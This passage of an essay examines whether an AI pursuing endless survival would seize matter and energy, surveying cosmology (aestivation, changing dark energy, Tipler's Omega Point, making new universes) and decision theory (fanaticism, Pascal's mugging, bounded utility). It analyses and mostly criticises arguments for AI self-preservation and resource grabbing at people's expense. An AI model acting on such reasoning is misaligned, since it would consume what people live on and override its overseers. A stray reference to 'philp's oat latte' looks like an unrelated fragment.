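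Barrow and Hervik expect lasting quintessence to be just as fatal. This sounds more pessimistic than Freese and Kinney's view, but the two papers address different questions. Quintessence could destroy the source of new energy that Barrow and Hervik study and still let a thinker live off energy it had already stored.

### Waiting for the cold

If thinking takes less energy as the universe cools, an AI might do best to save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced aliens are doing this now, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. Under this proposal, called aestivation after the word for sleeping through a hot season, a civilisation would expand, secure its raw materials, and then stay almost inactive while the universe cooled.

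The background radiation takes about 1.4 trillion years to fall to the horizon temperature. A joule of energy can then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, a civilisation could do more computation with the mass-energy of Earth alone at that point than with that of the whole observable universe now. The sky gets no colder after that, so waiting longer brings no further gain.

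Sandberg and colleagues recognised that the full gain is unattainable in practice. Close to 10^-30 K, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need around 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. At that rate, the 10^115 erasures they calculate it could make in total would take about 10^132 years. In a more realistic version, the civilisation runs at 10^-8 K, uses about as much power as a large present-day power plant, and makes 10^93 erasures.

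Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the argument for waiting. The argument assumes that a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, but the present universe has plenty of other places to put it.

An AI with a hot tank of water and a cold one can run an engine between them, use the work to erase its memory, and push the resulting entropy into the cold tank until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks are from that final state, not on the temperature of the sky, so it can erase as many today as it could in a trillion years.

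Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference in temperature within it. The only difference left is then between that matter and the sky. Using each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came would yield almost nothing, and the civilisation would get far more by waiting until the sky was coldest. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible early on, including matter that is useless today.

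The waiting hypothesis gives no assurance that a far-sighted AI would leave Earth alone for a trillion years, because even in the original version the civilisation collects its materials before it goes to sleep. After the correction, the civilisation also has no reason to be idle during that time.

Bennett and colleagues also mention in passing that such calculations rely on physics far beyond what experiments have tested. The full gain from waiting depends on how light behaves at energies near 10^-35 electronvolts, where even a minute photon mass would matter. Experiments show only that the photon's mass is below 10^-18 electronvolts, so they would have to become about 10^17 times more sensitive to check that it is small enough to ignore.

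### Reversible computing and the limits of memory

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing anything. It can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to return to its starting state. In principle, it needs to use energy only to set up the input and write down the answer. Quantum computers also work reversibly. An AI could therefore get far more thinking out of the Sun than the figure of 8 × 10^99 erasures implies.

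Some erasures remain unavoidable. Memory has to be blank before the AI can write on it, and blanking a used bit is an erasure. Heat also causes errors, as does quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Correcting an error means discarding the record of what went wrong, which is another erasure. Low temperatures and heavy components make errors rarer but don't eliminate them. At the horizon temperature, each correction uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilisation at the limits of physics eventually runs out of energy.

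Freese and Kinney considered whether quantum computing would change their results. A quantum computer might allow far more thinking on a given store of energy, but it cannot make a finite number of thoughts infinite.

Memory is also limited. Krauss and Starkman argue that the expansion of the universe dilutes both matter and information, so a civilisation can only ever gather a finite amount of either. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster could hold around 10^69 bits in practice. A machine with n bits has only 2^n possible states, so if it runs reversibly with no new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever.

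Whether that counts as endless survival depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants new theorems gains nothing by proving old ones again, but one that wants there to be happy experiences might count every repetition as a further gain. Freese and Kinney think that life might be immortal in a universe with the right dark energy, but that any individual would still be mortal because its memory is finite.

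The material of the memory may not last either. Dyson assumed that protons, which are part of every atom, never decay, though he admitted that physicists did not know this. Several theories predict that protons do decay, which would eventually destroy any memory made of solid matter. Sandberg and colleagues take 10^34 years as the earliest likely date for this.

Dyson calculated that even if protons are stable, quantum tunnelling makes solid matter flow like a liquid over about 10^65 years. Over 10 to the power 10^26 years, on the assumption he thought most likely, ordinary objects collapse into tiny black holes and evaporate. Dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would survive, which is why he imagined minds made of dust. An AI could keep repairing slower kinds of damage to its memory, but repairs require erasing information, which takes energy.

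### Whether dark energy is changing

Much of this depends on whether dark energy stays constant, and cosmologists have had some evidence since 2024 that it does not. The most important data come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that has recorded the spectra of 47 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of known size in the spacing of galaxies, and DESI uses that pattern as a ruler to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times.

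In 2025 DESI's results, combined with data on exploding stars and the background radiation, departed from a cosmological constant by 4.2σ. Revised data on the exploding stars have since reduced this to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, according to Lahav and Shah. Chance alone would produce a 3.2σ departure about once in 700 tries. The newest DESI analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements from gas clouds in the distant universe. It reports evidence for changing dark energy at 3.2σ, or 2.7σ without the exploding stars. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), based on the full six years of another survey, reports 3.0σ. All these results use DESI's galaxy measurements, so they do not confirm one another independently.

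Physicists usually wait for 5σ before they claim a discovery. Lahav and Shah explain that 3.2σ is equivalent to odds of only about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and they call the case "Not Proven", a verdict in Scottish law. They also worry that the model that best fits the data has dark energy growing denser and later thinning out, which the simplest kinds of quintessence cannot do. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find the evidence for the recent thinning compelling and the evidence for the earlier growth weaker.

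*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possible futures: dark energy could fade towards zero, recover its strength, or become negative.

If extended into the future, the current fits suggest that dark energy will fade. Lahav and Shah calculate that matter would dominate the universe again in about 6 billion years. The expansion rate would then resume its decline towards zero, and the horizon temperature would fall with it. Dyson's thinker could keep cooling indefinitely and would no longer be limited to 8 × 10^99 erasures from the Sun's energy. The other objections would still apply, including those about alarm clocks, finite memory and the decay of matter.

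Fading would not solve every problem. Barrow and Hervik's engines need an open universe and don't work in a flat one dominated by matter, which is the kind Lahav and Shah's calculation assumes. Krauss and Starkman warn that in such a universe life would end up either confined to a region with finite energy or inside an enormous black hole. And if the sky never stopped cooling, an AI waiting for the cold could always do better by waiting a little longer, and might never use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues think the decay of galaxies or of protons would force it to start.

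If dark energy recovered and kept strengthening without limit, the universe would end in a Big Rip, in which the expansion pulls apart galaxies and finally atoms. Thought would then end regardless of any schedule of sleeping and waking.

If dark energy became negative, it would pull the universe back together in a Big Crunch. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit one such model to the data and get a total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which about 19 billion are left. Using a different model, Gialamas and colleagues find a 93.8% preference for dark energy becoming negative in the future, which might lead to collapse. That percentage holds only if their model is right. Lahav and Shah say the data do not favour the collapsing models they consider. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a crunch a "remote possibility".

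A crunch would be the worst outcome for a patient AI, because it would arrive before the AI had completed 2% of its 1.4-trillion-year wait. Dyson's calculation also rules out endless thought in a simple collapsing universe, although Tipler claims in his Omega Point theory that a special kind of collapse would allow it.

Lahav and Shah expect the Rubin Observatory in Chile to find about a hundred times as many exploding stars as astronomers have found so far, and if the present values hold, three years of its data would probably be enough for a 5σ detection. That would establish how dark energy has behaved over the past several billion years, but endless survival depends on how it behaves for ever. Barrow and Hervik warn against extrapolating that far because "the tiniest of changes, however insignificant now, can dominate the ultimate behaviour."

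## Ways of outlasting the universe that need new physics

If dark energy never changes, an AI limited to known physics will eventually stop thinking, however carefully it saves energy. To continue forever, it would need a method that nobody yet knows to work. Turchin lists several dozen candidates in seven groups. An AI might draw energy from the destruction of the universe, move to another universe, prevent the end, live through it, or escape by manipulating time, perhaps by sending a tiny probe back to the early universe. It might also find that the problem was never real, perhaps because the universe is a simulation and its owners are willing to keep it running. The remaining group contains only ways to look for an answer, such as building a superintelligent AI to work on the problem.

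He thinks finding so many ideas this early may justify "cautious optimism". But a long list is weak evidence when little supports each idea, and several of his come from science fiction. He also raises a problem for every route to another universe. If minds can travel between universes, some should have arrived here, and nobody has seen any.

### The Omega Point

Tipler's 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality* sets out his Omega Point theory, in which the universe stops expanding and collapses to zero size in a finite time, and life fits an infinite number of thoughts into that time. If an AI proves its first theorem in a year and each later one in half the time of the one before, it will prove infinitely many in two years. In the same way, an AI in Tipler's collapsing universe would never have a last thought, even though the universe would end after a finite time.

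Thinking ever faster takes ever more energy. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains how a collapsing universe would supply it. Physicists count gravitational energy as negative, and in a closed universe, which has a finite volume and no edge, it exactly cancels the positive energy of matter and radiation. When such a universe shrinks to half its size, its gravitational energy becomes twice as negative, so the positive energy has to double to keep the total at zero. As the size falls towards zero, the energy available to life grows without limit.

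The universe must collapse, and light must be able to circle it infinitely many times before the end, so that no region ever loses contact with the rest. Tipler accepts that a collapse of this kind would be infinitely improbable unless life steered it, first in one direction and then in another. Turchin doubts that matter would swing between directions like this, because most collapsing objects rotate, and rotation keeps most of their matter in one plane.

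Four years after the book appeared, astronomers reported that the universe's expansion was speeding up. Tipler had predicted an acceleration, but only during the collapse, and he accepts that if the present one lasts forever, life will die out and his theory is false. According to Turchin, measurements have also contradicted the values the theory required for the expansion rate and for the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012. *Three's a Crowd* argues that the discovery of a large positive cosmological constant is a good reason to doubt any theory in which the universe collapses. This record prompted Turchin's remark about how quickly such ideas become obsolete.

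Tipler's later defence incorporates the universe's accelerating expansion into his theory. He starts from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that a complete description of the present fixes both the past and the future. Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole destroys information when it evaporates completely, which would violate unitarity. In a universe that expands for ever, every black hole eventually evaporates. Tipler concludes that the universe must collapse before that happens, so something must stop the acceleration.

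Tipler thinks life will stop the universe's accelerating expansion. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) he traces dark energy to the Higgs field, which he says cannot settle into its lowest state while the universe contains more matter than antimatter. If future civilisations convert enough matter into energy, the field will settle, the acceleration will stop, and the universe will collapse. They would want to do this anyway, because fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7% of its mass as energy and Tipler's process would release all of it. But the conversion has to happen everywhere, including beyond the cosmic horizon, which no civilisation from here can reach. Tipler infers that other civilisations must exist, roughly 10 billion light years apart, and that they will all do the same.

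Tipler states what would refute his theory and proposes a test. If he is right, the background radiation should pass through a poor conductor more easily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature. But his case for a collapse depends on Hawking's argument, and he reports that many physicists, including the astronomer Martin Rees, do not accept it. If information gets out of evaporating black holes, unitarity gives no reason to expect a collapse. Even if dark energy turned negative and caused a collapse, life would still have to steer it.

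This route would require an AI to use everything within its reach. Tipler expects intelligent life to resemble "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", and he argues that it would go extinct if there were any final limit on how much matter it converts. An AI that believed him would have a reason to use up the matter that people live on.

### Making a new universe

An AI that could not save this universe might try to make another. The idea comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded enormously in a fraction of a second. The driving force was a false vacuum, a state of space whose energy density stays the same as it expands, so that a tiny patch can grow into a whole universe. Guth, who helped found the theory, calculates in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that a patch 10^-24 centimetres across, with a mass of about 10 kilograms,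 might be enough. That mass is equivalent to about 9 × 10^17 joules, which the Sun gives off in two billionths of a second. The hard part is compressing the mass to around 10^60 times the density of an atomic nucleus.

A further obstacle is that, under a few general assumptions, classical physics allows a patch to become a universe only if it starts from a singularity, a point of infinite density, as Guth and Edward Farhi showed. No such singularity seems to be available, and a patch made any other way would grow to a maximum size and then collapse. Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, asked whether quantum tunnelling could carry the patch past this barrier to a larger size, from which it would keep growing. Their method gave a solution that did not describe a proper space, so they extended it and offered the resulting probability as a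 conjecture. Another group reached the same answer by a different calculation.

Physicists still disagree about whether this can happen. Leonard Susskind, in *Three Impossible Theories* (2021), argues that the proposal conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that entropy cannot fall. Somebody who went through the process would end up in a space with much less entropy, and the predicted rate does not match the rate that the reverse process implies. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021) argues instead that new universes should form at some rate above zero because no conservation law forbids it.

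If they can form, the odds are still terrible. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds as

P ≈ exp(−C / H²)

Here C is a constant of about 1, and H is the expansion rate of the new universe, in units where 1 marks the Planck scale, at which present theories of gravity break down. For the kind of inflation Guth considered, H is about 10^-7, so the chance is about one in 10 to the power 43 trillion. Guth says that anyone working in a laboratory must treat it as "equivalent to zero". The chance is higher for patches very close to the critical mass of 10 kilograms.

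If an AI turned all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into such patches, it would have about 10^52 attempts, and its odds would improve to one in 10^(43 trillion − 52). More energy would raise the chance of success, but by too little to matter.

A new universe would help the AI to survive only if something could pass into it. Garriga and colleagues suggest sending a device that would rebuild an approximation of the civilisation that sent it. An AI that cared only about having its goal pursued, by any copy, could count this as survival. But the device would have to be smaller than the new universe's horizon, or the expansion would tear it apart, and this limits the information it can carry:

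I ≤ 1 / (12H²)

A slower expansion leaves room for more information but makes success less likely. Combining the two formulas gives P ≈ exp(−12CI) for the largest message that fits, so each extra bit cuts the chance by a factor of thousands. At Guth's energies the limit is around 10^13 bits, which is more than the human genome and less than all the books in the Library of Congress. Sending even a single book would take far more attempts than there are particles in the visible universe.

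Others doubt that anything could get through. Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, explain that from outside, the new universe would look like a tiny black hole. A wormhole, or tunnel through space, would connect it to ours and pinch shut as the new universe grew. According to *How to create a universe*, no path, even for light, leads from the black hole to the region containing the new universe. *A Dying Universe* presents a more hopeful view, that information and perhaps matter could pass before the wormhole closed, but notes that physicists dispute this.

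Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, thinks inflation would stretch any written message so far that the new universe's inhabitants would spend billions of years in the corner of a single letter. He thinks a message might survive only if it were written into the new universe's physical laws, such as the masses of its particles. He also rules out drawing energy from the new universe, because that would violate the conservation of energy. The AI that stayed behind would therefore still run out of energy, and it might never learn whether it had made a universe or a black hole.

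Garriga and colleagues see some hope. Certain quantum states have negative energy density, and enough of it in one place might let an AI make a universe without tunnelling. Under a related conjecture, there is a limit to how much space can curve, and every black hole already leads to a new universe. An AI would then only need to drop a well-made container into a black hole, which would not take unlimited energy. Two of the group, Garriga and Vilenkin, later argued in *Many worlds in one* that sending messages is "a rather useless activity". They think every possible history already happens infinitely often somewhere, so a finite number of messages would not make it more likely that somebody receives one.

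### Exceptions to the second law

Turchin's list also includes ways around the second law of thermodynamics, such as Maxwell's demon, a 19th-century thought experiment. A gatekeeper stands between two boxes of gas at the same temperature and lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One box warms up, the other cools down, and an engine can run on the difference. With such a gatekeeper, an AI could turn its waste heat back into free energy forever.

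The usual reply is that the gatekeeper has to keep records. Each bit it records about the molecules yields at most kT ln 2 of work. By the Landauer limit, erasing that bit to reuse the memory takes at least as much work, so the net gain is zero at best. An AI could escape this only by beating the Landauer limit or by finding an endless supply of blank memory. Known physics rules out the endless supply because the amount of matter within the AI's horizon is finite. Nobody has built a machine that beats the Landauer limit over a complete cycle.

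Turchin also suggests drawing energy from empty space. On the standard account of dark energy, space contains energy, but an AI could extract it only if space had a lower-energy state to fall into. If it has one, our vacuum is a false vacuum, and a bubble of the lower state would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Turchin proposes that an AI might start such a bubble on purpose and compute with the energy in its walls. He calls this very speculative, but no more so than the Omega Point.

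If an AI found a real exception to the second law, it could keep reusing the same energy. Once it had enough to start, it would have little reason to take more from people, so this form of step 2 would weaken step 4.

### How likely a useful discovery is

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2026) gives a 25% chance that gravity does not follow quantum theory. He gives a 10% chance to "post-quantum" measurements, which would reveal more about a quantum system than present theory allows. He gives a 4% chance that these measurements would make much more powerful computers possible in theory, and a 1% chance that they would do so in the medium term. He also gives a 20% chance to new physical laws connected with consciousness.

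These figures are personal judgements, and Kent expects many readers to find them high. He has bet one case of wine against a colleague's hundred that physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. His reasons include that what happens in a quantum measurement is still an unsolved problem, and that scientists have historically tended to be too confident in their current theories.

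Kent is far less hopeful about energy, and sees no plausible reason to expect a new way of generating it. Sub-atomic physics since the 1930s gives no sign of one, and neither do essentially all the serious theories that go beyond the accepted account of particles. This counts only moderately against Tipler's plan to convert whole atoms into energy, because Kent is mainly concerned with the next 30 years and Tipler with billions of years. The discoveries Kent considers more likely would improve computing. A better computer could prove more theorems with a given store of energy, but the energy would still run out.

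The philosopher Clément Vidal focuses more on what a civilisation would want. In *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) he argues that an intelligent civilisation will be driven to produce a new universe once it understands that its own will run down. *The Beginning and the End* develops the idea into a theory in which intelligent life makes universes suited to further life. Vidal warns that speculation of this kind often turns out to be wrong, because it extends present theories to energies and timescales far beyond any experiment.

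Vidal may be right about the motive, but a strong motive does not make it more likely that creating universes is physically possible. He also suspects that no message could pass from one universe to another. If so, the makers would die with their own universe and leave something like offspring. That might satisfy an AI that wanted life to continue somewhere, but it would not help one that had to exist itself to prove theorems. Vidal's reason for spending energy on making universes therefore does not depend on endless survival.

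### What the search would cost

An AI could use vast resources looking for an escape that does not exist. Turchin cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's view that studying quantum gravity would take a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a particle would take more than 300,000 years to complete one lap. If each metre of the ring weighed as much as a metre of the main magnets in the Large Hadron Collider, the biggest accelerator today, the whole ring would weigh slightly more than the Earth. A galaxy contains plenty of matter to build the ring, but the AI would have to collect it, power the machine and wait for the results.

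The AI might lose more by waiting for an answer than by using matter to find it. If the answer takes the billions of years of observation that Turchin considers possible, the expansion of the universe will carry more and more galaxies permanently out of reach. If the AI delayed its own spread until it had an answer, it would then have less matter to use. It could avoid this loss by gathering matter first and deciding later what to do with it, but that would be no safer for people.

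Turchin notes that larger experiments also bring a greater risk of triggering false vacuum decay, possibly through tiny black holes. He cites an estimate by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark that the chance of a natural catastrophe of this kind is less than 1% per billion years. Physicists often add that cosmic rays collide at higher energies than any present collider can reach, and that these collisions have done no harm. Neither point would be very reassuring about a machine built to go far beyond the energy of any known cosmic ray.

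Kent has long argued that even small risks of this kind deserve attention. Around 2000 he criticised safety studies of whether a collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could start a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. One upper bound on the probability was 2 × 10^-5. Multiplying that by the world's population gives about 100,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. An AI that hoped to live for ever could lose its own future in such an accident, so it might decide not to run some experiments.

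## From a tiny chance of endless life to an overriding priority

Most of the proposed routes to endless survival look very unlikely to work. If step 3 is right, that hardly matters, because even a 10^-20 chance of something infinitely valuable outweighs any finite gain.

This is why defenders of the argument are not persuaded when critics call the physics unproven. They also have a good reason not to set the probability at zero. An AI that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never raise it, because new evidence only multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is zero. Astronomers learned only in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up, so a careful reasoner would accept that today's picture of the far future may be wrong.

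Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine where this reasoning could lead. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that nobody can obtain anything of infinite value. They are right. They can spend their resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into infinite payoffs. If they put infinite value first, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue even as they grow more certain that it will fail. If the argument from endless survival is correct, an AI would do the same.

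### If endless life has infinite value

The trouble with infinite value is that it makes every option equally good. Say an AI that devotes a whole galaxy to the search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of living for ever. An idle AI has some chance too, perhaps one in a trillion, since somebody else might find a way out and take it along. The expected utilities are

0.001 × ∞ = ∞

0.000000000001 × ∞ = ∞

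The two options tie, so the AI has no reason to prefer the galaxy to doing nothing. philp's oat latte gets its infinite score in the same way.

Infinite losses make the problem worse. If a theorem-proving AI might live for ever, a rival might also capture it and make it destroy proofs for ever. Its expected utility then contains infinity minus infinity, which is undefined because it has no single answer. For example, removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, but removing all the whole numbers leaves none. However small the chance of endless loss, the AI cannot use its expected utility to choose between actions.

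The usual repair is to stop multiplying and compare the probabilities of the infinite outcome directly. Imagine that the AI has two plans:

- Plan A gives it a two-in-a-billion chance of endless life, and otherwise destroys it at once.
- Plan B gives it a one-in-a-billion chance of endless life, and otherwise a trillion years of proving theorems.

Beckstead and Thomas show how step 3 leads the AI to pick plan A under the repaired rule. Assume that plan A succeeds whenever plan B does, so that the plans are equally good in those cases. In all the others, plan B gives a finite life, while plan A still gives a small chance of an endless one, which by step 3 is better than any finite life. Plan A is therefore at least as good in every case and better in most.

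This restores the argument's conclusion, but finite goods now count only when two plans have exactly the same chance of endless life. The theorem-prover would put off every proof for as long as the energy could raise that chance at all, and it might never prove a theorem, because under this rule even a trillion-year delay doesn't count against a plan that raises the chance.

The AI would also need to know which plan has the higher chance of endless survival, and it often couldn't. For example, it might have to judge whether burning a star today would make endless survival more or less likely. Even a difference in the thirtieth decimal place would determine which plan to choose, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. If endless loss is also possible, the AI has to weigh one infinite outcome against another, and it can't do that just by knowing that both are infinite.

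Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the obsession might change less in practice than one would expect. For people, the best way to reach an infinite payoff is probably to build a civilisation that flourishes and lasts, which is also the best way to reach a very large finite one. Infinite value might likewise change an AI's reasons more than its behaviour for a long time, because staying safe, learning physics and gathering resources would help it survive for a trillion years as well as forever.

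### If value is finite but has no ceiling

Defenders can keep most of the argument without infinite value. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of theorems it proves, so that twice as many are always twice as good. This utility has no upper bound, so for any probability, however small, some finite number of theorems is large enough to make up for it. A 10^-20 chance of proving 10^60 theorems has an expected value of 10^40 theorems, so the AI would choose it over a guaranteed 10^39.

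Pascal's mugging exploits this. A stranger asks the AI for a kilowatt-hour of energy and promises enough computing power to prove 10^30 theorems in return. The AI is almost certain that he is lying and refuses. He then promises 10^40, then 10^50. He can add ten zeros in a second, but to cancel the effect, the AI would have to consider the promise ten billion times less likely to be true. If that probability falls more slowly than his promises grow, he will eventually name a finite number that the AI accepts.

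An AI could defend itself by doubting promises in proportion to their size. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that one well-known way of assigning probabilities does not do this. That method gives some probability to every computer program that might be producing the AI's observations, with less for longer programs.

A short program can produce an enormous number, and as programs get longer, the largest number they can produce grows faster than any computable formula. The possible payoffs therefore grow much faster than the probabilities shrink, so the AI's sum of probability times utility never settles on a value. The paper proves that if a computer can calculate the utility function, the sums settle only when utility is bounded.

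de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, draws the consequence for an AI choosing between whole plans of action. If its utility is computable, unbounded and dependent only on what it perceives, expected utility gives it no way to choose. de Blanc lists several ways out. The AI could care about the world itself and not just its perceptions, though a similar proof might cover some of those cases. It could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate. The simplest remedy, he thinks, is a bounded utility function.

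These results weaken step 3 more than they support it. An AI whose expected utility sums don't converge has no more reason to collect energy than to sit idle. A working AI must avoid this problem somehow, and if it does so by having bounded utility, the tiny chance of endless life has much less influence on its decisions.

### The price of fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Decision theorists call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of a vast gain to any certain modest gain. This preference is surprisingly hard to avoid, even though it sounds like a plain mistake.

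Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, and he dies that night.

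He has only three options. He can be fanatical and approve of the final ticket. He can be timid and at some point refuse a tiny extra risk, no matter how many more years he could gain. Or he can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

If an AI is fanatical, step 3 follows without any arithmetic on infinities. Such an AI prefers a 10^-20 chance of some very long finite life to a guaranteed million years. Endless life is better still, so the AI must also prefer a 10^-20 chance of endless life to the guaranteed million years. This is the best version of step 3, but it depends on the AI being fanatical.

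Fanaticism has odd results of its own. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

But every actual game ends with a finite prize, so a fanatical AI would give back any prize it won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view leads to gambles like this, even without expected utility, as long as an option that is at least as good as another in every case is at least as good overall.

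The consequences they draw from timidity look no better. Suppose two gambles each depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is already close to the highest possible value, the extra second matters more than the extra years, so the first gamble is better.

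A timid view can also make the value of helping people here depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies, since that affects how close the world is to the ceiling. Nor does a timid view rule out long shots. In a near-perfect utopia, a timid planner might pass up a benefit to everyone in favor of one that would help a few people only if, as is unlikely, the history books are wrong and the past was terrible. If the books are right, the world is near the ceiling and the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing.

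Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is correct. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let events in ancient Egypt affect present choices. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. In Wilkinson's example, as Harris retells it in *Summary*, a donor can spend £1,500 either on mosquito nets that will almost certainly save a life or on a project to simulate brains so that life can continue indefinitely. The project is "probably physically impossible". *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* specifies the technology as computers made of positronium, in which an electron pairs with its antiparticle. A donor who maximizes expected value gives the money to the project.

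Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. But he needs more contentious premises to reach even a weak form of fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by the arguments from remote events, because the general principles behind them also count against fanaticism.

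All of this concerns which gambles are really better. To predict what an AI will do, a defender of step 3 also has to show that the AI would act on the correct theory, and then that fanaticism is the correct theory. Beckstead and Thomas describe one way an AI might become fanatical without being convinced. Suppose it is unsure which of several theories of value is right, and handles this by adding up their utility functions, each with a weight:

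u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If even one of these functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either, however small that function's weight. So an AI that was 99.9% sure of a bounded theory would still be fanatical. This is a problem for designers who want an AI to stay uncertain about human values. They could avoid it by having the AI follow whichever theory it finds most probable, or by putting a ceiling on every function it considers.

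### Ignoring very small probabilities

People mostly ignore far-fetched possibilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended this in 1714, and several philosophers still defend it. An AI that treated any chance below one in 100,000 as zero would refuse to pay Pascal's mugger.

The simple version of the rule fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. "Ten more years of life" might have a probability of one half, but those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. An AI that ignored all of them would ignore the ten years too. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the AI set aside only the best and worst results, whose combined probability is below the threshold, and use them only to break ties.

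Even the repaired rule makes a sharp distinction between probabilities that seem nearly the same. With a threshold of 0.00001, the AI gives almost no weight to a prize with a probability just below it, but will give up any certain good for a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011.

The rule therefore protects people only if physics makes endless life extremely unlikely. The AI would ignore a chance of 10^-20. But if dark energy is fading and the other obstacles can be overcome, the chance might be one in a thousand, which is too high for the AI to ignore under this rule. An AI that judged each gamble by its median result would be safer, because it would disregard endless life unless the chance was at least one half.

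### If value has a ceiling

Bounded utility deals with step 3 more thoroughly. Call the highest possible value 1, and suppose that a long but finite life already gives the AI 0.99. Endless life can then add at most 0.01, and a 10^-20 chance of it adds at most

10^-20 × 0.01 = 10^-22

For example, suppose the long life lasts a billion years and each further billion years would close 99% of the remaining gap. The last second of the first billion years is then worth about 1.5 × 10^-18, roughly 15,000 times as much as the gamble. The AI would therefore give up at most about 70 microseconds of its life for a 10^-20 chance of endless life.

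The discounting AI described under step 1 has such a ceiling, because the total value it assigns to even endless years is finite.

If utility has a ceiling, the size of the probability matters again, and so does the physics it depends on. If the chance of endless life were 10%, the gamble would add at most 0.001 to the AI's expected utility, and the AI would give up more than 20 million of its billion years for it. So the objection that the physics is unproven is strong if the AI's utility is bounded, but weak if the AI is fanatical.

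The position of the ceiling also matters, because an AI that needed 10^100 years to get halfway to its highest value would behave for any foreseeable time as if it had no ceiling. Even an AI at 0.99 still prefers 0.991, and it may take extra energy to get there if doing so has no downside for it.

### Whether a capable AI has to care

Lučiūnas's claim that a possible infinite outcome would dominate any rational agent's behaviour drew several objections. In the comments on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, one critic replied that infinite value is an assumption. The critic compared it to dividing by zero, where asking how probable the answer is makes no sense because arithmetic allows no answer. Lučiūnas asked why infinite value should be impossible when scientists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite.

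Another critic raised the problem of infinite losses. If an action has a 99% chance of infinite gain and a 0.001% chance of infinite loss, its expected utility is undefined. Lučiūnas answered that a breakdown in the mathematics does not prove that the outcome can't happen. That is true, but if the calculation gives no answer, he cannot use it to predict that the AI will seek power.

The same critic said that some imaginable outcomes would have infinite value for him personally, but that he saw no reason why a very capable program should care about them. Lučiūnas replied that the critic was disagreeing with Pascal's mugging. That was true, but it did not defend Lučiūnas's own argument, which starts from Pascal's mugging.

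The critics have the stronger argument. Greater intelligence would help an AI work out what is possible, perhaps including whether the universe is infinite. But the utility of an outcome depends on the AI's preferences, which greater intelligence would not determine. An AI that cared only about its first thousand theorems could learn that the universe is infinite and still place no value on the next one.

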